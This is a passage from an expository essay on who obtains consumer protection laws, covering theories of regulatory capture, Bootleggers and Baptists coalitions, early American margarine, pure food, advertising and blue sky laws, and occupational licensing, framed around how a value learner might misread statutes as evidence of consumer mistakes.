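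So a safety law can begin as a defeat for an industry and later help its biggest firms. Peltzman's example is drug testing, which large companies can afford more easily than small innovators. A learner would have to identify who obtained each amendment as well as who obtained the original law.

Organized groups can also lose favours they have enjoyed for decades. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman recalls working in 1970 and 1971 on a plan to deregulate trucking and railways. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the planners that most members had truckers and a branch of the truckers' union in their districts. The plan failed. In 1975 Ford, by then president, asked his advisers for a deregulation bill within eighteen months, and much of the old plan soon became law. Peltzman attributes the change to inflation, which had made falling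 prices valuable to politicians, and to Congress being tired of paying for a bankrupt railway. In his model, this means voters had begun to react more strongly to prices, but the model can't predict when that will happen.

Capture can weaken a law as well as create one. Carpenter and the historian David Moss call it corrosive capture when companies persuade an agency to weaken a rule that would have protected the public. A weakened rule can lead a value learner to miss a real mistake (a false negative), whereas a law that keeps out competitors can lead it to infer a mistake that doesn't exist (a false positive). Distrusting every law that sellers supported would reduce only the false positives.

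### What to look for in consumer statutes

If private-interest theory is right, consumer laws should appear where sellers are well organized, even if few buyers have been harmed. Sellers should propose the laws or campaign for them. The laws should restrict who may sell more than how they sell. They should often contain a grandfather clause, which exempts people already in the trade. After the laws pass, prices and sellers' incomes should rise with little improvement in quality. Laws that cost sellers money should be rarer, and should pass mainly when buyers' losses are too large to ignore or when another organized group wants them.

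Some of these predictions fit public-interest theory equally well. For example, both theories imply that occupations serving the public will be licensed more often than occupations serving companies. Stigler emphasized that companies can fight a licensing law, but they can also judge a contractor's work for themselves, so they have less need for the law's protection.

A grandfather clause is stronger evidence that a licensing law serves existing producers, because an incompetent locksmith is no safer for having started before the law passed. But legislators may have wanted to avoid ruining people who had practised for years, or may have needed their support to pass a law that would protect future customers. The evidence is stronger if the law also raised prices without improving the work.

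Stigler said it would contradict his theory if a group with more to gain and lower costs of organizing lost to a group with less to gain and higher costs. Suppose a law would save ten million consumers $1 each and cost 2,000 locksmiths $8,000 each. If the consumers won the law on their own against the locksmiths' united opposition, that would count against the theory. Consumer safety laws that passed despite industry opposition may come close to such a case, unless someone else was organizing on the buyers' behalf.

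## The view that statutes come from mixed coalitions and fallible lawmakers

Consumers often have someone organizing on their behalf. Reformers sometimes campaign alongside sellers who expect to profit, and they sometimes win even when a whole industry opposes them. Several scholars have therefore studied how public judgment and private gain combine in the same law. Others point out that legislators and voters misjudge risks just as consumers do, so a law can rest on an error even if no lobby paid for it.

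### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described one such combination in a 1983 article, "Bootleggers and Baptists", which drew on his experience as a federal regulator. Parts of the United States made liquor shops close on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on religious grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, also gained because they had no legal competitors on Sundays.

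The two groups can support the same law without ever meeting, and each supplies what the other lacks. A legislator can't tell voters that she closed the shops to help bootleggers, so she needs the Baptists' reasons. The Baptists may have little money for her campaign and may move on to another cause once the law passes, while the bootleggers have money and an income that depends on the law lasting.

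Baptists and bootleggers can want the same law and still disagree about its details. A Sunday law that punished drinkers as well as shopkeepers might please the Baptists, but the bootleggers would lose their customers. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described a real dispute of this kind in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). Environmentalists wanted power stations to emit less sulphur, and many stations could have done so cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. Producers of higher-sulphur eastern coal backed a rule that in practice made new stations install expensive scrubbers whatever coal they burned. Congress wrote that approach into law in 1977, with environmentalists' support.

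Consumer law can develop in the same way. Reformers who expose the sale of coloured syrup as honey might win a honey law, and the honey producers who help draft it might extend it to blends of honey and syrup. A value learner that rightly trusts the law about syrup could then be wrong to trust it about blends.

Even the sincere members of the coalition may not be judging what is good for the buyer. The Baptists thought Sunday drinking was wrong, but a man who disagreed and enjoyed his Sunday whisky was not making a mistake by his own standards.

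McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel (2019), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking*, looked for Yandle's coalitions in federal data. They reasoned that lobbying openly for private gain risks a scandal, and that a moral argument reduces the risk. Such arguments should be easier to find for rules about health, safety and the environment (social regulation) than for rules about prices and market entry (economic regulation). They therefore expected political spending to increase social regulation more than economic regulation.

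The researchers compared 29 industries' lobbying from 1998 to 2012 with the number of restrictions federal agencies had placed on each. In their model with the most controls, ten percentage points of extra growth in an industry's cumulative lobbying was associated with about 0.9 percent more social regulation and about 1.3 percent less economic regulation the next year. For campaign contributions, the gap between the two kinds of regulation was less than a quarter as large.

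This pattern fits Yandle's theory, but it would also appear if companies lobbied because a safety agency was about to regulate them. McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out. They argue that a correlation in either direction would still show that lobbies respond to the risk of scandal. But if carmakers fight a safety rule and lose, lobbying spending and regulation rise together even though no one hid behind a moral argument.

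The study also inferred moral arguments from which agency wrote a rule rather than measuring them, which works badly for consumer law. The Food and Drug Administration counts as a social regulator, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau count as economic ones. Yet campaigners against deceptive advertisements and payday loans have plenty of moral arguments. Lobbying records may also miss the most important coalitions, because bootleggers can fund the Baptists and let them do the campaigning, as the economist Jason Shogren suggested in 1990.

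### Reformers who take on an industry

Yandle's coalition requires a group that profits from the law. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that some laws pass without such a group. He classified laws by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's name for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Antitrust law |
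| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Labour law that sets unions against employers |
| Many | A few | Client politics | Occupational licensing |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Car safety standards |

Olson's and Stigler's reasoning explains client politics well, but it suggests that entrepreneurial politics should rarely succeed. Wilson answered that a skilled campaigner can represent people who never organize. The campaigner exposes a scandal, puts the industry on the defensive and ties the bill to values that most voters share.

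His model was Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who attacked the car industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). General Motors hired detectives to investigate Nader's private life. When this came out in March 1966, the company's president had to apologize to him before a Senate subcommittee, with the press watching. Congress passed a car safety law that September. Nader did not need to collect a small sum from every driver, because newspapers publicized his cause for free, and senators who took his side shared in the publicity.

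A learner has less reason to suspect that a law like this is a disguised barrier to competition, since the sellers fought it. But this kind of politics favours hazards that make a good story with a villain. The detectives made the law more likely to pass, although they had nothing to do with how dangerous the cars were. An equally dangerous product made by a more careful company might have escaped regulation for years.

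### Advocates and lawyers as interests

Reformers have interests of their own. An advocacy group needs donors and victories, and a lawyer who sues on behalf of consumers needs fees. In the United States, state consumer protection acts gave both much of what they needed.

Pridgen's *Wrecking Ball Disguised as Law Reform* (2015), a defence of these acts, explains how they arose. In the late 1960s, critics were calling the FTC weak and inefficient. The agency helped draft a model law against unfair or deceptive practices for the states to adopt, and within a few years every state had such a statute. At first it seemed that only officials would enforce these statutes, but most states soon let consumers sue too.

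Few consumers could have afforded to sue under the older law of fraud. A buyer had to prove that the seller meant to deceive her, and a lawyer would have cost more than most purchases were worth. Legislatures therefore required sellers who lost in court to pay the buyer's lawyer, and many set minimum damages or set damages at two or three times the buyer's loss. In 1969 the attorney general of Massachusetts predicted that private suits would make lawyers in the state "a host of new consumer protectors".

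Like bootleggers, these lawyers profit from a law that others defend on moral grounds. That doesn't make the law bad, since a lawyer who earns fees by finding dishonest car dealers will probably find some. But he has reason to want a broad definition of deception and a low standard of proof, and to choose the cases that pay best over those where buyers have made the worst mistakes.

The Searle Civil Justice Institute, which Pridgen calls a conservative think tank, sponsored a study of how far private suits had departed from the FTC's standards. As Butler and Wright (2011) explain in *Are State Consumer Protection Acts Really Little-FTC Acts?*, five experts, four of them former senior officials in the FTC's consumer protection bureau, read one-page summaries of court cases. Fifty were a random sample of claims, and another fifty were claims that consumers had clearly won. The experts judged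 whether the seller's conduct was illegal under FTC policy and whether the agency would have acted on it.

The institute gave the main results in a later report, *State Consumer Protection Acts and Costs to Consumers*. The panel thought that 22 percent of ordinary claims involved illegal conduct and that the FTC would have acted on 12 percent. Even among the claims that consumers had won, it considered the conduct legal in almost 40 percent. (The abstract of Butler and Wright's article puts this last figure at nearly half.)

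The 12 percent is unsurprising, because the state acts were meant to cover small cases that the FTC would not pursue. The 22 percent includes claims that courts rejected, so it reflects what lawyers attempt more than what the statutes prohibit. The figure for winning claims is more troubling for a learner, because a court had found that those sellers broke the law. But Pridgen objects that the institute never named the experts or released the list of cases, so nobody can check the experts' verdicts. The experts also had at most three hours to judge sixty summaries in the first round.

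Some of the disagreement may concern which buyers the law should protect. Until 1983 the FTC could act against claims that might deceive only "the ignorant, and the unthinking and the credulous". Since then it has asked whether a practice would mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and the panel applied this newer test. A court using the older test could reach a different verdict on the same advertisement while agreeing on the facts. The court's verdict might be more useful to a learner trying to work out what a credulous buyer really wanted.

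Business groups have used the study in their own campaign. Pridgen describes a model law that would make private suits much harder to bring. It comes from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which promotes model laws to state legislators. She says the Searle study is the main empirical support for one argument for the law, that state courts have gone further than the FTC would. The institute later reported that car insurance tended to cost more in states that gave consumers easier access to court. It acknowledged that few states had changed their laws during the period, and that it couldn't tell whether buyers were worse off overall.

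### Why similar consumers get different laws

Comparing states can help show which of these groups gets results. In *The Political Economy of Consumer Protection*, Meier (1987) analyzed 22 laws across all fifty states in terms of the influence of industry, consumer groups, regulators and elected officials. Because sellers might want a consumer law or resist it, he set out two opposite hypotheses, that states with stronger industries would have more such laws and that they would have fewer.

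Meier also showed that earlier researchers had tied their data only loosely to their theories. One study of four consumer laws measured the strength of consumers by the number of retail outlets, even though retailers are sellers, and measured pressure from industry by the poverty rate. Still, three of the four earlier studies he reviewed found that richer states passed more consumer laws, so a learner that counted statutes might conclude that people in rich states make more mistakes.

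Legislatures themselves sometimes organize consumers. Between 1970 and 1995, 31 American states created public offices to argue for consumers when gas and electricity companies asked regulators for higher prices. In *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) studied when states created these offices. Earlier work by Holburn and Pablo Spiller had found that the offices reduced the rate of return that regulators allowed electricity companies by 0.19 to 0.37 percentage points.

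In any one year, a typical state had an estimated 2.6 percent chance of creating an office. The chance rose to about 11 percent where Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governorship. Among those Democratic governments, it ranged from 20 percent for those with the weakest prospects of staying in power to less than 1 percent for the safest. Holburn and Vanden Bergh argue that a party that fears defeat wants to create something its successors will find hard to undo, while a secure party can supervise the regulators itself. They knew of no state that had abolished its office.

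The fear of defeat mattered only for offices that represented households and small businesses. Offices that also represented factories appeared mainly in states with a lot of industry. So the households' weakness may have helped them, because it gave a friendly government more reason to create a permanent advocate for them. This goes against Olson's expectation that a diffuse interest will lose, but the evidence is fragile. The researchers detected the effect when they judged a government's prospects by its party's recent record, but not when they used the results of later elections.

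If they are right, the date of such a law is weak evidence about consumers. A learner that treated the law's passage as evidence about household electricity bills would partly be learning about a governing party's worries over the next election.

Organization can also influence what a law contains. *National Approaches to Consumer Protection in France and Germany, 1970-1990* (Trumbull, 1999) compared two countries that began passing many consumer laws in the 1970s. Germany treated shoppers as market participants who needed better information, while France treated them as citizens whom the state should shield from risk.

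Trumbull traces the difference to how each side was organized. French consumer groups gained political weight by holding boycotts and rallies, and they faced poorly coordinated producers. German groups had few individual members and offered technical expertise, and they faced an industry used to acting together. French companies would have preferred to negotiate. Between 1978 and 1983 consumer groups signed hundreds of agreements with trade associations, but individual companies often ignored the agreements because they feared their competitors would too. Industry therefore lost its best alternative to direct regulation.

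Trumbull argues that the French and German ideas of the consumer came out of the political struggles of the 1970s and early 1980s. His explanation doesn't require shoppers in the two countries to judge danger differently, but a learner that took both countries' laws at face value might conclude that French shoppers misjudge dangers that Germans can avoid with a good label. Two countries are too few, though, to rule out older cultural differences as a cause.

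Like Peltzman, Trumbull notes that companies can come to benefit from rules they once resisted, in this case because the rules keep out foreign competitors. So an industry's support for an old law is poor evidence that the industry got it passed.

### Lawmakers make mistakes too

Most of these accounts assume that lobbies and legislators know what they are doing. Behavioural public choice drops this assumption and applies the psychology of consumer error to voters and officials.

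"Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" (1999), by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, describes how public alarm about a danger can grow. People tend to judge how common a danger is by how easily they can think of an example. A vivid report gets people talking, which makes the danger easier to recall and so seem more common. People who know little about the subject take their neighbours' alarm as evidence, and those who have doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Campaigners who understand this process can start it deliberately.

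To see how much knowledge a group can lose this way, suppose the 101 legislators from the jury theorem, each with a 55 percent chance of judging a product correctly, speak in turn instead of voting independently. Each gives her own judgment the same weight as any earlier one she can infer. If the first two call the product dangerous, the third will agree even if she privately thinks it safe, because she is outnumbered two to one. Everyone after her will do the same, so their statements add no information.

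The first two speakers are both right 30 percent of the time and both wrong 20 percent of the time. If they disagree, the next two are in the same position. The legislature will therefore settle on the right answer only about 60 percent of the time, rather than 84 percent, although it may look unanimous.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples was Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. In February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* reported that it could cause cancer in children. Apple sales fell, and within months the manufacturer withdrew Alar from use on food. Kuran and Sunstein thought the alarm far exceeded the evidence. Defenders of the campaign against Alar reply that, before the broadcast, federal regulators already considered one of its breakdown products a probable carcinogen and planned to ban Alar. Both sides could be right, since Alar may have been a real hazard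 whose size the public greatly overestimated.

Kuran and Sunstein accepted that a cascade can also spread a true belief or draw attention to a neglected danger. In a 2006 review of Sunstein's later work, Dan Kahan and colleagues made the deeper objection that people's fears often express their values, including their views about what sort of society they want. On that view, a law passed in response to public alarm may give a learner some evidence of what voters value, even when it overstates a risk.

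The economist Edward Glaeser compared officials with consumers in "Paternalism and Psychology" (2006), arguing that people put more effort into correcting their beliefs when errors cost them more. The woman who renewed her $300 loan ten times had a reason to reconsider because she paid $495 in fees, while a legislator who misjudges such loans pays none of those fees. Voters also have little reason to correct him. If a better law would save a voter $495 and her vote had a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the matter, studying the question would be worth about a twentieth of a cent to her. Glaeser added that misleading a few officials costs less than misleading millions of shoppers.

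One reply is that a government can spread the cost of finding out the facts across many people. If a misleading label costs ten million people $2 each, an agency could spend $1 million investigating it and still save them far more. Officials also decide without the pressure of a due date.

The survey of payday borrowers in Indiana provides some support for both sides. Only new borrowers misjudged their future borrowing, which fits Glaeser's view that people learn from costly errors. But borrowers still wanted help borrowing less, so understanding the problem had not been enough to solve it.

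Experiments give little reason to think officials are immune to such biases. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) tested elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel alongside ordinary citizens. The politicians were more inclined than the citizens to keep backing a failing project because of what it had already cost, and to favour whichever policy was described as the status quo.

An error of this kind does not show up in lobbying records. Suppose a legislature bans payday renewals after a television report about one ruined family, and no bank, credit union or advocacy group gains from the ban. A learner that checked the law for hidden beneficiaries would find none and might therefore trust it more, even if most borrowers were unlike that family.

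## Who obtained the early food, advertising and securities laws

Between the 1880s and the 1930s, American legislatures passed laws against disguised foods, false advertisements and worthless shares. Supporters defended all of these laws as protection for deceived buyers. Historians and economists have used votes, prices and dates of adoption to work out who obtained them, and the answer differs from law to law.

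### Butter, milk and their rivals

Margarine reached American shops in the early 1870s. It became popular with working-class households because it was much cheaper than butter, as Law and Libecap (2006) recount in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*. Dairy producers called it "the greasy counterfeit" and asked legislators to restrict it.

Dairy producers had good reason to complain of deception, since chemists were finding butter that sellers had mixed with margarine. In the Oleomargarine Act of 1886, Congress required margarine makers to mark and stamp their product. The Act also taxed margarine at two cents a pound and charged yearly fees of $600 for a manufacturer, $480 for a wholesaler and $48 for a retailer.

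A stamp identifies the contents of the tub for the buyer. The tax gave her no further information, because it applied equally to margarine that everyone knew was margarine. Retailers paid the same fee however little they sold, so a grocer who sold 480 pounds a year would have needed to charge ten cents more per pound to recover it. Licensing dealers may have helped inspectors find the dishonest ones, but fees this high also discouraged honest shops from stocking margarine.

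Some states banned margarine in restaurants, boarding houses or prisons. A restaurant ban might prevent some deception, since diners can't see the package, but prison officials buying in bulk would know what they were getting. Law and Libecap conclude that legislators passed these state laws primarily to benefit dairy farmers. Congress repealed the federal margarine taxes in 1950, but Wisconsin, a dairy state, did not allow yellow margarine until 1967.

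Filled milk is skimmed milk with vegetable oil in place of the butterfat. One brand, Milnut, was cheap because its makers could sell the butterfat separately, and it kept without refrigeration. According to SCOTUSblog, it was also safe to drink, and the dairy industry lobbied Congress to ban it from interstate trade. Congress did so in the Filled Milk Act of 1923, calling filled milk "injurious to the public health". But as Constituting America notes in *United States v. Carolene Products Co. (1938) (Part 2)*, Congress's own investigators had concluded that the product caused problems only when sellers passed it off as real milk, so an honest label would have dealt with them.

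Supporters of the Act had a better argument about nutrition. Coconut oil lacks the vitamin A found in butterfat, which mattered to infants raised on tinned milk. When the government prosecuted Milnut's maker, the Carolene Products Company, the company replied that the law was meant to protect established milk producers. According to the National Constitution Center's summary, the Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1938 because it was rationally related to public health and safety. Under that test, the justices did not have to decide whether the ban made anyone healthier. By the time of a second case in 1944, the company was adding vitamins A and D, but the Court upheld its conviction because buyers might still confuse the product with ordinary milk.

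In a 1987 article reprinted as *The True Story of Carolene Products* (Miller, 1997), the legal scholar Geoffrey Miller called the Act a plain example of special-interest legislation and pointed out that supermarkets now sell filled milk again. He writes that the Supreme Court's decision "has been overruled", but this is inexact. *A Constitutional Double-Standard on Minorities*, in The American Spectator, explains that a federal district court struck down the ban in 1972 and that the Supreme Court has never repudiated its own ruling. In a later opinion, quoted by Blackman (2012) in *Constitutional Faces Charles Hauser President of Milnot*, a court noted that most states had come to permit properly labelled filled milk, and that the dangers by then attributed to cholesterol in animal fat had been almost unknown when Congress passed the Act.

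Both laws fit private-interest theory closely. Organized sellers campaigned for them and stood to profit, and the laws restricted more than was needed to prevent deception. But scholars retell these cases because the dairy lobby's part in them was so obvious, which means the cases can't be used to estimate how common such laws were.

### Pure food

Nearly every state passed a general pure food law between 1880 and 1900. These laws were broader than the margarine laws and usually milder, mainly requiring labels to disclose mixtures and impurities. Sellers were watering milk, adding cottonseed oil to lard, and putting glucose and preservatives in tinned goods without saying so. Law and Libecap quote a member of Congress who argued in the 1880s that a buyer who can't spot a paper-soled shoe in the shop will find out by wearing it, but only a scientist can detect adulterated food. Public-interest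 theory draws the same distinction between goods people can judge by trying them and goods they can't.

In *The Origins of State Pure Food Regulation* (2003), the economist Marc Law tested this explanation against private-interest theory, using state-level data on food prices and consumption. Makers of traditional foods would have welcomed the laws under either theory, so their support doesn't show which is right. But the theories predict different effects on shoppers. If the laws merely suppressed cheap substitutes, people should have paid more and bought less. If the laws solved a lemons problem, people should have trusted labelled food more and bought more of it at a given price. Law concluded that the evidence fitted the lemons explanation better.

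*Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era* (Law 2024), a survey of this research, reports that states were also more likely to adopt these laws where measures of traditional food manufacturing and of consumer concern were higher. One would expect this if honest producers and worried buyers both wanted the laws.

However, only about half of the states gave an agency the job of enforcing their laws, and elsewhere the laws had little effect. Law and Libecap blame small budgets more than pressure from manufacturers. A learner that counted statutes would give an unenforced law the same weight as one backed by chemists and inspectors.

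A national law took longer, because almost every draft would have helped some producers against others. Makers of cream-of-tartar baking powder wanted rules that would hurt makers of a cheaper alum-based powder. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted special labels on blended whiskey, and the blenders opposed this. In 1892 the Senate passed a bill that hog farmers favoured because cottonseed oil was going into lard, but the oil's producers blocked it in the House of Representatives.

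In the autumn of 1905, *Collier's* magazine published articles by Samuel Hopkins Adams on patent medicines, which were sold directly to the public and often contained alcohol or opiates. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act the following June. Law and Libecap compared two Senate votes to find out what had changed. In March 1903, 32 percent of the senators in their data voted to take up a similar bill. In February 1906, 71 percent voted for the bill that became the Act.

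The economists estimated how each senator's chance of voting yes varied with the interests in his state. They measured the medicine trade by its output per person, and reformers partly by the dues members paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol. The table gives the estimated changes in percentage points for an otherwise average senator. An asterisk marks estimates statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

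| Difference between senators | 1903 vote | 1906 vote |
|---|---|---|
| State makes $1 more of patent medicine per person | −14* | −4 |
| State produces blended whiskey | −13* | −2 |
| State produces straight whiskey | +42* | +39* |
| Temperance dues one standard deviation higher | +5 | +15* |
| Senator is a Republican | +10 | +38 |

Straight whiskey mattered in both votes, which suggests that legislators weren't concerned only with buyers who couldn't detect adulteration. The strength of the temperance union became significant only after the articles appeared, but its effect then suggests that producers weren't the only influence. Senators from states with more doctors were also somewhat more likely to vote yes in 1906. The American Medical Association thought patent medicines dangerous, but these medicines also competed with doctors. Law and Libecap conclude that producers, reformers and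 federal officials all shaped the bill, and that the press broke the deadlock between them.

Their evidence that the press changed the vote is weaker than the table suggests. The estimate for temperance dues rose between the two votes by only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, if one treats the votes as independent, and researchers usually want about two. The whiskey estimates rest on three blending states and four distilling states, which together had at most fourteen senators. A senator who quietly helped to keep a bill off the floor in 1903 might also have hesitated to vote against a popular bill in 1906. Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, the meat-packing novel that often gets credit for the Act, came out as a book a few days after the Senate vote, although a newspaper had already serialized it.

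The temperance union also represents consumers poorly. Its members wanted patent medicines regulated because they contained alcohol, which put them on the same side as the whiskey distillers, much as Yandle's Baptists were on the same side as the bootleggers. Some buyers didn't know their tonic was mostly alcohol, while others bought it for the alcohol. The union objected to both purchases, but an honest label would have changed only the first group's choice.

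None of the campaigners got exactly what they wanted. Harvey Wiley, the federal chemist who had promoted the bill for years and whose bureau would enforce it, at first favoured straight whiskey makers and firms that didn't use preservatives. His successors had no such ties, and the Act led to few restrictions on entry. The bureau improved many foods by advising and certifying manufacturers, but it failed to control false claims about patent medicines, partly because a 1912 amendment required it to prove fraud in court. A learner that used the bureau's successful cases as its labels would miss the products that had alarmed the public most.

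### Truth in advertising

Campaigns against false advertising began within the advertising trade. In 1911 *Printers' Ink*, a trade magazine, published a model statute that made false advertising a crime, whether or not the advertiser meant to deceive. Advertising clubs lobbied for it, and within about a decade most states had passed some version.

The advertising trade had an interest in being believed. If readers learned that half of all advertised bargains were fake, they would ignore the genuine ones too. Honest shops would then pay less for advertising space, and the magazines and agencies that sold it would lose money along with the shops. A criminal penalty could make advertisements more credible than any single advertiser's promise to be honest.

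Established shops might also have wanted the laws to hold back new competitors, which have to advertise to attract customers. A vague offence of misleading the public would make aggressive price advertising risky. Zeynep Hansen and Marc Law compared the two explanations in "The Political Economy of Truth-in-Advertising Regulation during the Progressive Era" (2008). They found the evidence more consistent with firms trying to make advertising credible than with firms trying to restrict their competitors' advertising. In his later survey, Law counts this research among the studies that support public-interest theory.

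It is hard to tell the two explanations apart from the campaign itself, because the same clubs would have lobbied for the same statute under either one. Later changes in advertising are more informative. A law that made readers trust advertisements should lead honest sellers to buy more of them, whereas a law that deterred discounters should lead to fewer advertised bargains and higher prices.

Even on the favourable reading, these laws are poor evidence of consumers' mistakes. A woman who crosses town for a "half-price" coat that was never sold at full price has acted sensibly on false information, as has a borrower whose lender hid a fee.

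### Blue sky laws

State securities laws come closer to judging the buyer's decision. Kansas passed the first in 1911 at the urging of its bank commissioner, J. N. Dolley. With some exceptions, sellers needed his permission to sell shares or bonds to the Kansas public, and he was to grant it only if "in his judgment" the security promised a fair return. People called such statutes blue sky laws because promoters were said to be selling nothing but "so many feet of blue sky".

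Dolley's defenders argued that the courts could act only after investors had lost their money. The Legal History Blog (2009) explains that fraud was also hard to prove, because promoters mostly offered opinions or kept quiet about defects, and neither was illegal. Opponents called the laws paternalistic and predicted "a nation of fools and weaklings". They had a point about paternalism, since under the Kansas law even an investor who knew all the facts about a risky mine could not buy its shares from a company that Dolley had refused.

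Dolley was also a small-town banker, and after surveying the state's banks he reported that customers were withdrawing deposits to buy securities. He promised that his law would keep "Kansas money in Kansas". In a 1991 article, Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller credited the securities laws largely to small banks and the officials who regulated them. Agrawal (2009) sets out their reasoning in *The Impact of Investor Protection Law on Corporate Policy*. Registration makes securities more expensive to issue, companies pass the cost on to investors, and some investors then leave their savings in the bank.

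Claims about the amount of fraud came partly from Dolley, who had reason to make it look large. In 1912 his office reported investigating between 1,400 and 1,500 companies and granting permits to fewer than 100. A contemporary who examined the commissioner's records up to April 1913 found only 111 applications, 49 of them successful. Dolley may have been counting companies that never formally applied. A refusal also did not prove fraud, since it showed only that he disapproved of the investment.

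Paul Mahoney tested Macey and Miller's explanation against others in *The Origins of the Blue-Sky Laws* (Mahoney, 2003). By 1931, 47 of the 48 states had passed such a law, so he could not compare states that wanted one with states that didn't. He used event history analysis, which asks how soon each state acted. For each year, the method considers only the states that still have no law and estimates how their chance of adopting one depends on their characteristics. A common version is

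h(t) = h<sub>0</sub>(t) · exp(β<sub>1</sub>P + β<sub>2</sub>B)

where h(t) is the rate of adoption at time t among states that have not yet adopted, h<sub>0</sub>(t) is the rate for a baseline state, P measures the strength of progressive reformers, and B measures how common small banks are. If β<sub>1</sub> is 0.7, each extra unit of P roughly doubles the rate, since exp(0.7) is about 2.

If small banks had driven the adoption of securities laws, states with many of them should have acted early even where reformers were weak. If reformers had driven it, the number of small banks should have had little predictive value after accounting for reformers' strength. Mahoney found that the strength of progressive lobbies heavily influenced whether a state adopted a law, but the prevalence of small banks had more influence on which type it adopted. He also found that stricter laws raised small banks'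 profits.

The reformers, then, seem to have won the argument for having a law, while the small banks had more say in what it contained. A learner that checked only who campaigned for the statute would miss the banks' influence. The finding about profits is less decisive than it looks, though, because public-interest theory also predicts that small banks' profits would rise. A law that kept savers from handing their money to swindlers would have left more of it on deposit.

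Agrawal looked for clearer evidence in the accounts of mining companies, which were notorious for fraud. After a state passed its law, mining companies paid out about 10 percent more in dividends and increased their physical capital by at least 36 percent. If the laws had mainly burdened companies that needed capital, these companies should have suffered. They also sold more without raising prices, which suggests that the laws were not shielding established companies from competitors. Michigan and West Virginia provided a check on these results. Both passed laws in 1913 that courts soon struck down, then passed modified ones in 1915. Companies there changed their behaviour only after the second laws.

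Mahoney and Jianping Mei suspected that this research looked only at the companies the laws had helped. A company that Dolley turned away might never have grown large enough for its shares to trade publicly and appear in Agrawal's data. In a draft paper, *Measuring the Effect of Blue Sky Laws on Capital Formation*, Mahoney and Mei (2025) used census figures on all capital employed in manufacturing. This capital grew more slowly in states that adopted the laws. To estimate what would have happened in Kansas without its law, they compared it with a weighted average of states that adopted laws later or never. That average had closely matched Kansas in earlier years, but by 1914 manufacturing capital per person in Kansas was 16 percent below it. They repeated the exercise for each of 21 other states, as if each had passed a law when Kansas did. None showed so large a gap relative to how closely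 its average had matched it in earlier years.

Both sets of results could be right. An official who would be blamed for any fraud he let through, but not for a factory that was never built, has reason to refuse too often. Large companies with established reputations could gain from investors' greater confidence while small, unfamiliar ones went without funds. Mahoney and Mei's evidence is limited because the census took place only every five years and the states that adopted early were already less industrial. It also concerns the supply of capital, not the welfare of savers. A farmer who left his money in the bank may have been better off even if fewer factories were built in his state.

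None of these studies measures how the securities Dolley rejected performed, so they don't establish whether his refusals identified real mistakes. In the Securities Act of 1933, Congress instead required companies to disclose facts to investors and let investors decide whether to buy.

### What adoption dates can show

Adoption dates are public, precise and available for every state, and they can count strongly against a theory. If the states with the most small banks had been the last to adopt strict blue sky laws, Macey and Miller's explanation would be hard to defend. The evidence is more persuasive when a second set of decisions shows the same pattern. Kroszner and Strahan found such a pattern for a different law in *What Drives Deregulation*, a study of how states lifted their limits on bank branches in the late twentieth century. States tended to act earlier where the likely winners,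 such as large banks, were strong relative to the likely losers, such as small banks and insurers. The same interests also explained how members of Congress voted on branching across state lines.

Dates are less informative about causes that affect every state at once. Suppose no state would act without a national wave of share fraud, which gives each state a 10 percent chance of passing a law each year, and strong reformers double that chance. After five years, 41 percent of states with weak reformers and 67 percent of those with strong ones would have a law. After twenty years, 88 and 99 percent would. A study of the dates would correctly find that reformers mattered, but it could easily miss the role of the fraud.

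Each measure can also stand for more than one thing. Small banks were common in rural states, where travelling share salesmen may have found many of their victims, so early adoption there could reflect either the banks' lobbying or the farmers' losses. Researchers can add a separate measure of fraud, but for the 1910s they have little evidence beyond complaints, which the SEC Historical Society describes in *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* as a mixture of "real and spurious".

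Legislatures also copy one another. By the end of 1913, twenty-four states had followed Kansas, and half of them kept closely to its statute. In *Wrestling with Reform*, the SEC Historical Society describes people in Iowa, South Dakota and Minnesota writing to Kansas for copies or advice. If the legislators who copied Kansas relied on Dolley's figures instead of investigating for themselves, a learner that counted the thirteen similar laws as separate findings about investors would give far too much weight to one bank commissioner's opinion.

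## Who obtained occupational licensing

Occupational licensing laws forbid people to practise an occupation without a government permit. They give officials power over workers similar to J. N. Dolley's power to stop a company from selling its shares in Kansas. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2022) report in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* that about a quarter of American workers hold a licence, more than twice the share who belong to a union. A value learner could read each licensing law as a label marking the hiring of an unlicensed practitioner as a mistake.

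### What a licence adds to a certificate

Applicants for a licence usually have to complete a set amount of training, pass an examination and pay a fee. The requirements can differ widely between states even for the same work. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Occupational Licensing* reports that barbers needed 2,100 hours of training in Iowa and 800 in New Hampshire.

The law also defines a scope of practice, meaning the tasks that only licensed people may do. If a state counts cleaning teeth as dentistry, an unlicensed person who cleans teeth for money commits an offence, even if she tells every customer she isn't a dentist. A licensing board usually decides who qualifies and pursues people who work without a licence. When these boards spread in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, their members came largely from the occupations they licensed, as Law and Kim (2004)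 note in *Specialization and Regulation*.

States can also use certification or registration, which are less restrictive than licensing. Under state certification, anyone may do the work, but only people who have met the state's standard may use a particular title. Under registration, practitioners give the government their names and sometimes pass a background check or post a bond, but they need no qualifications.

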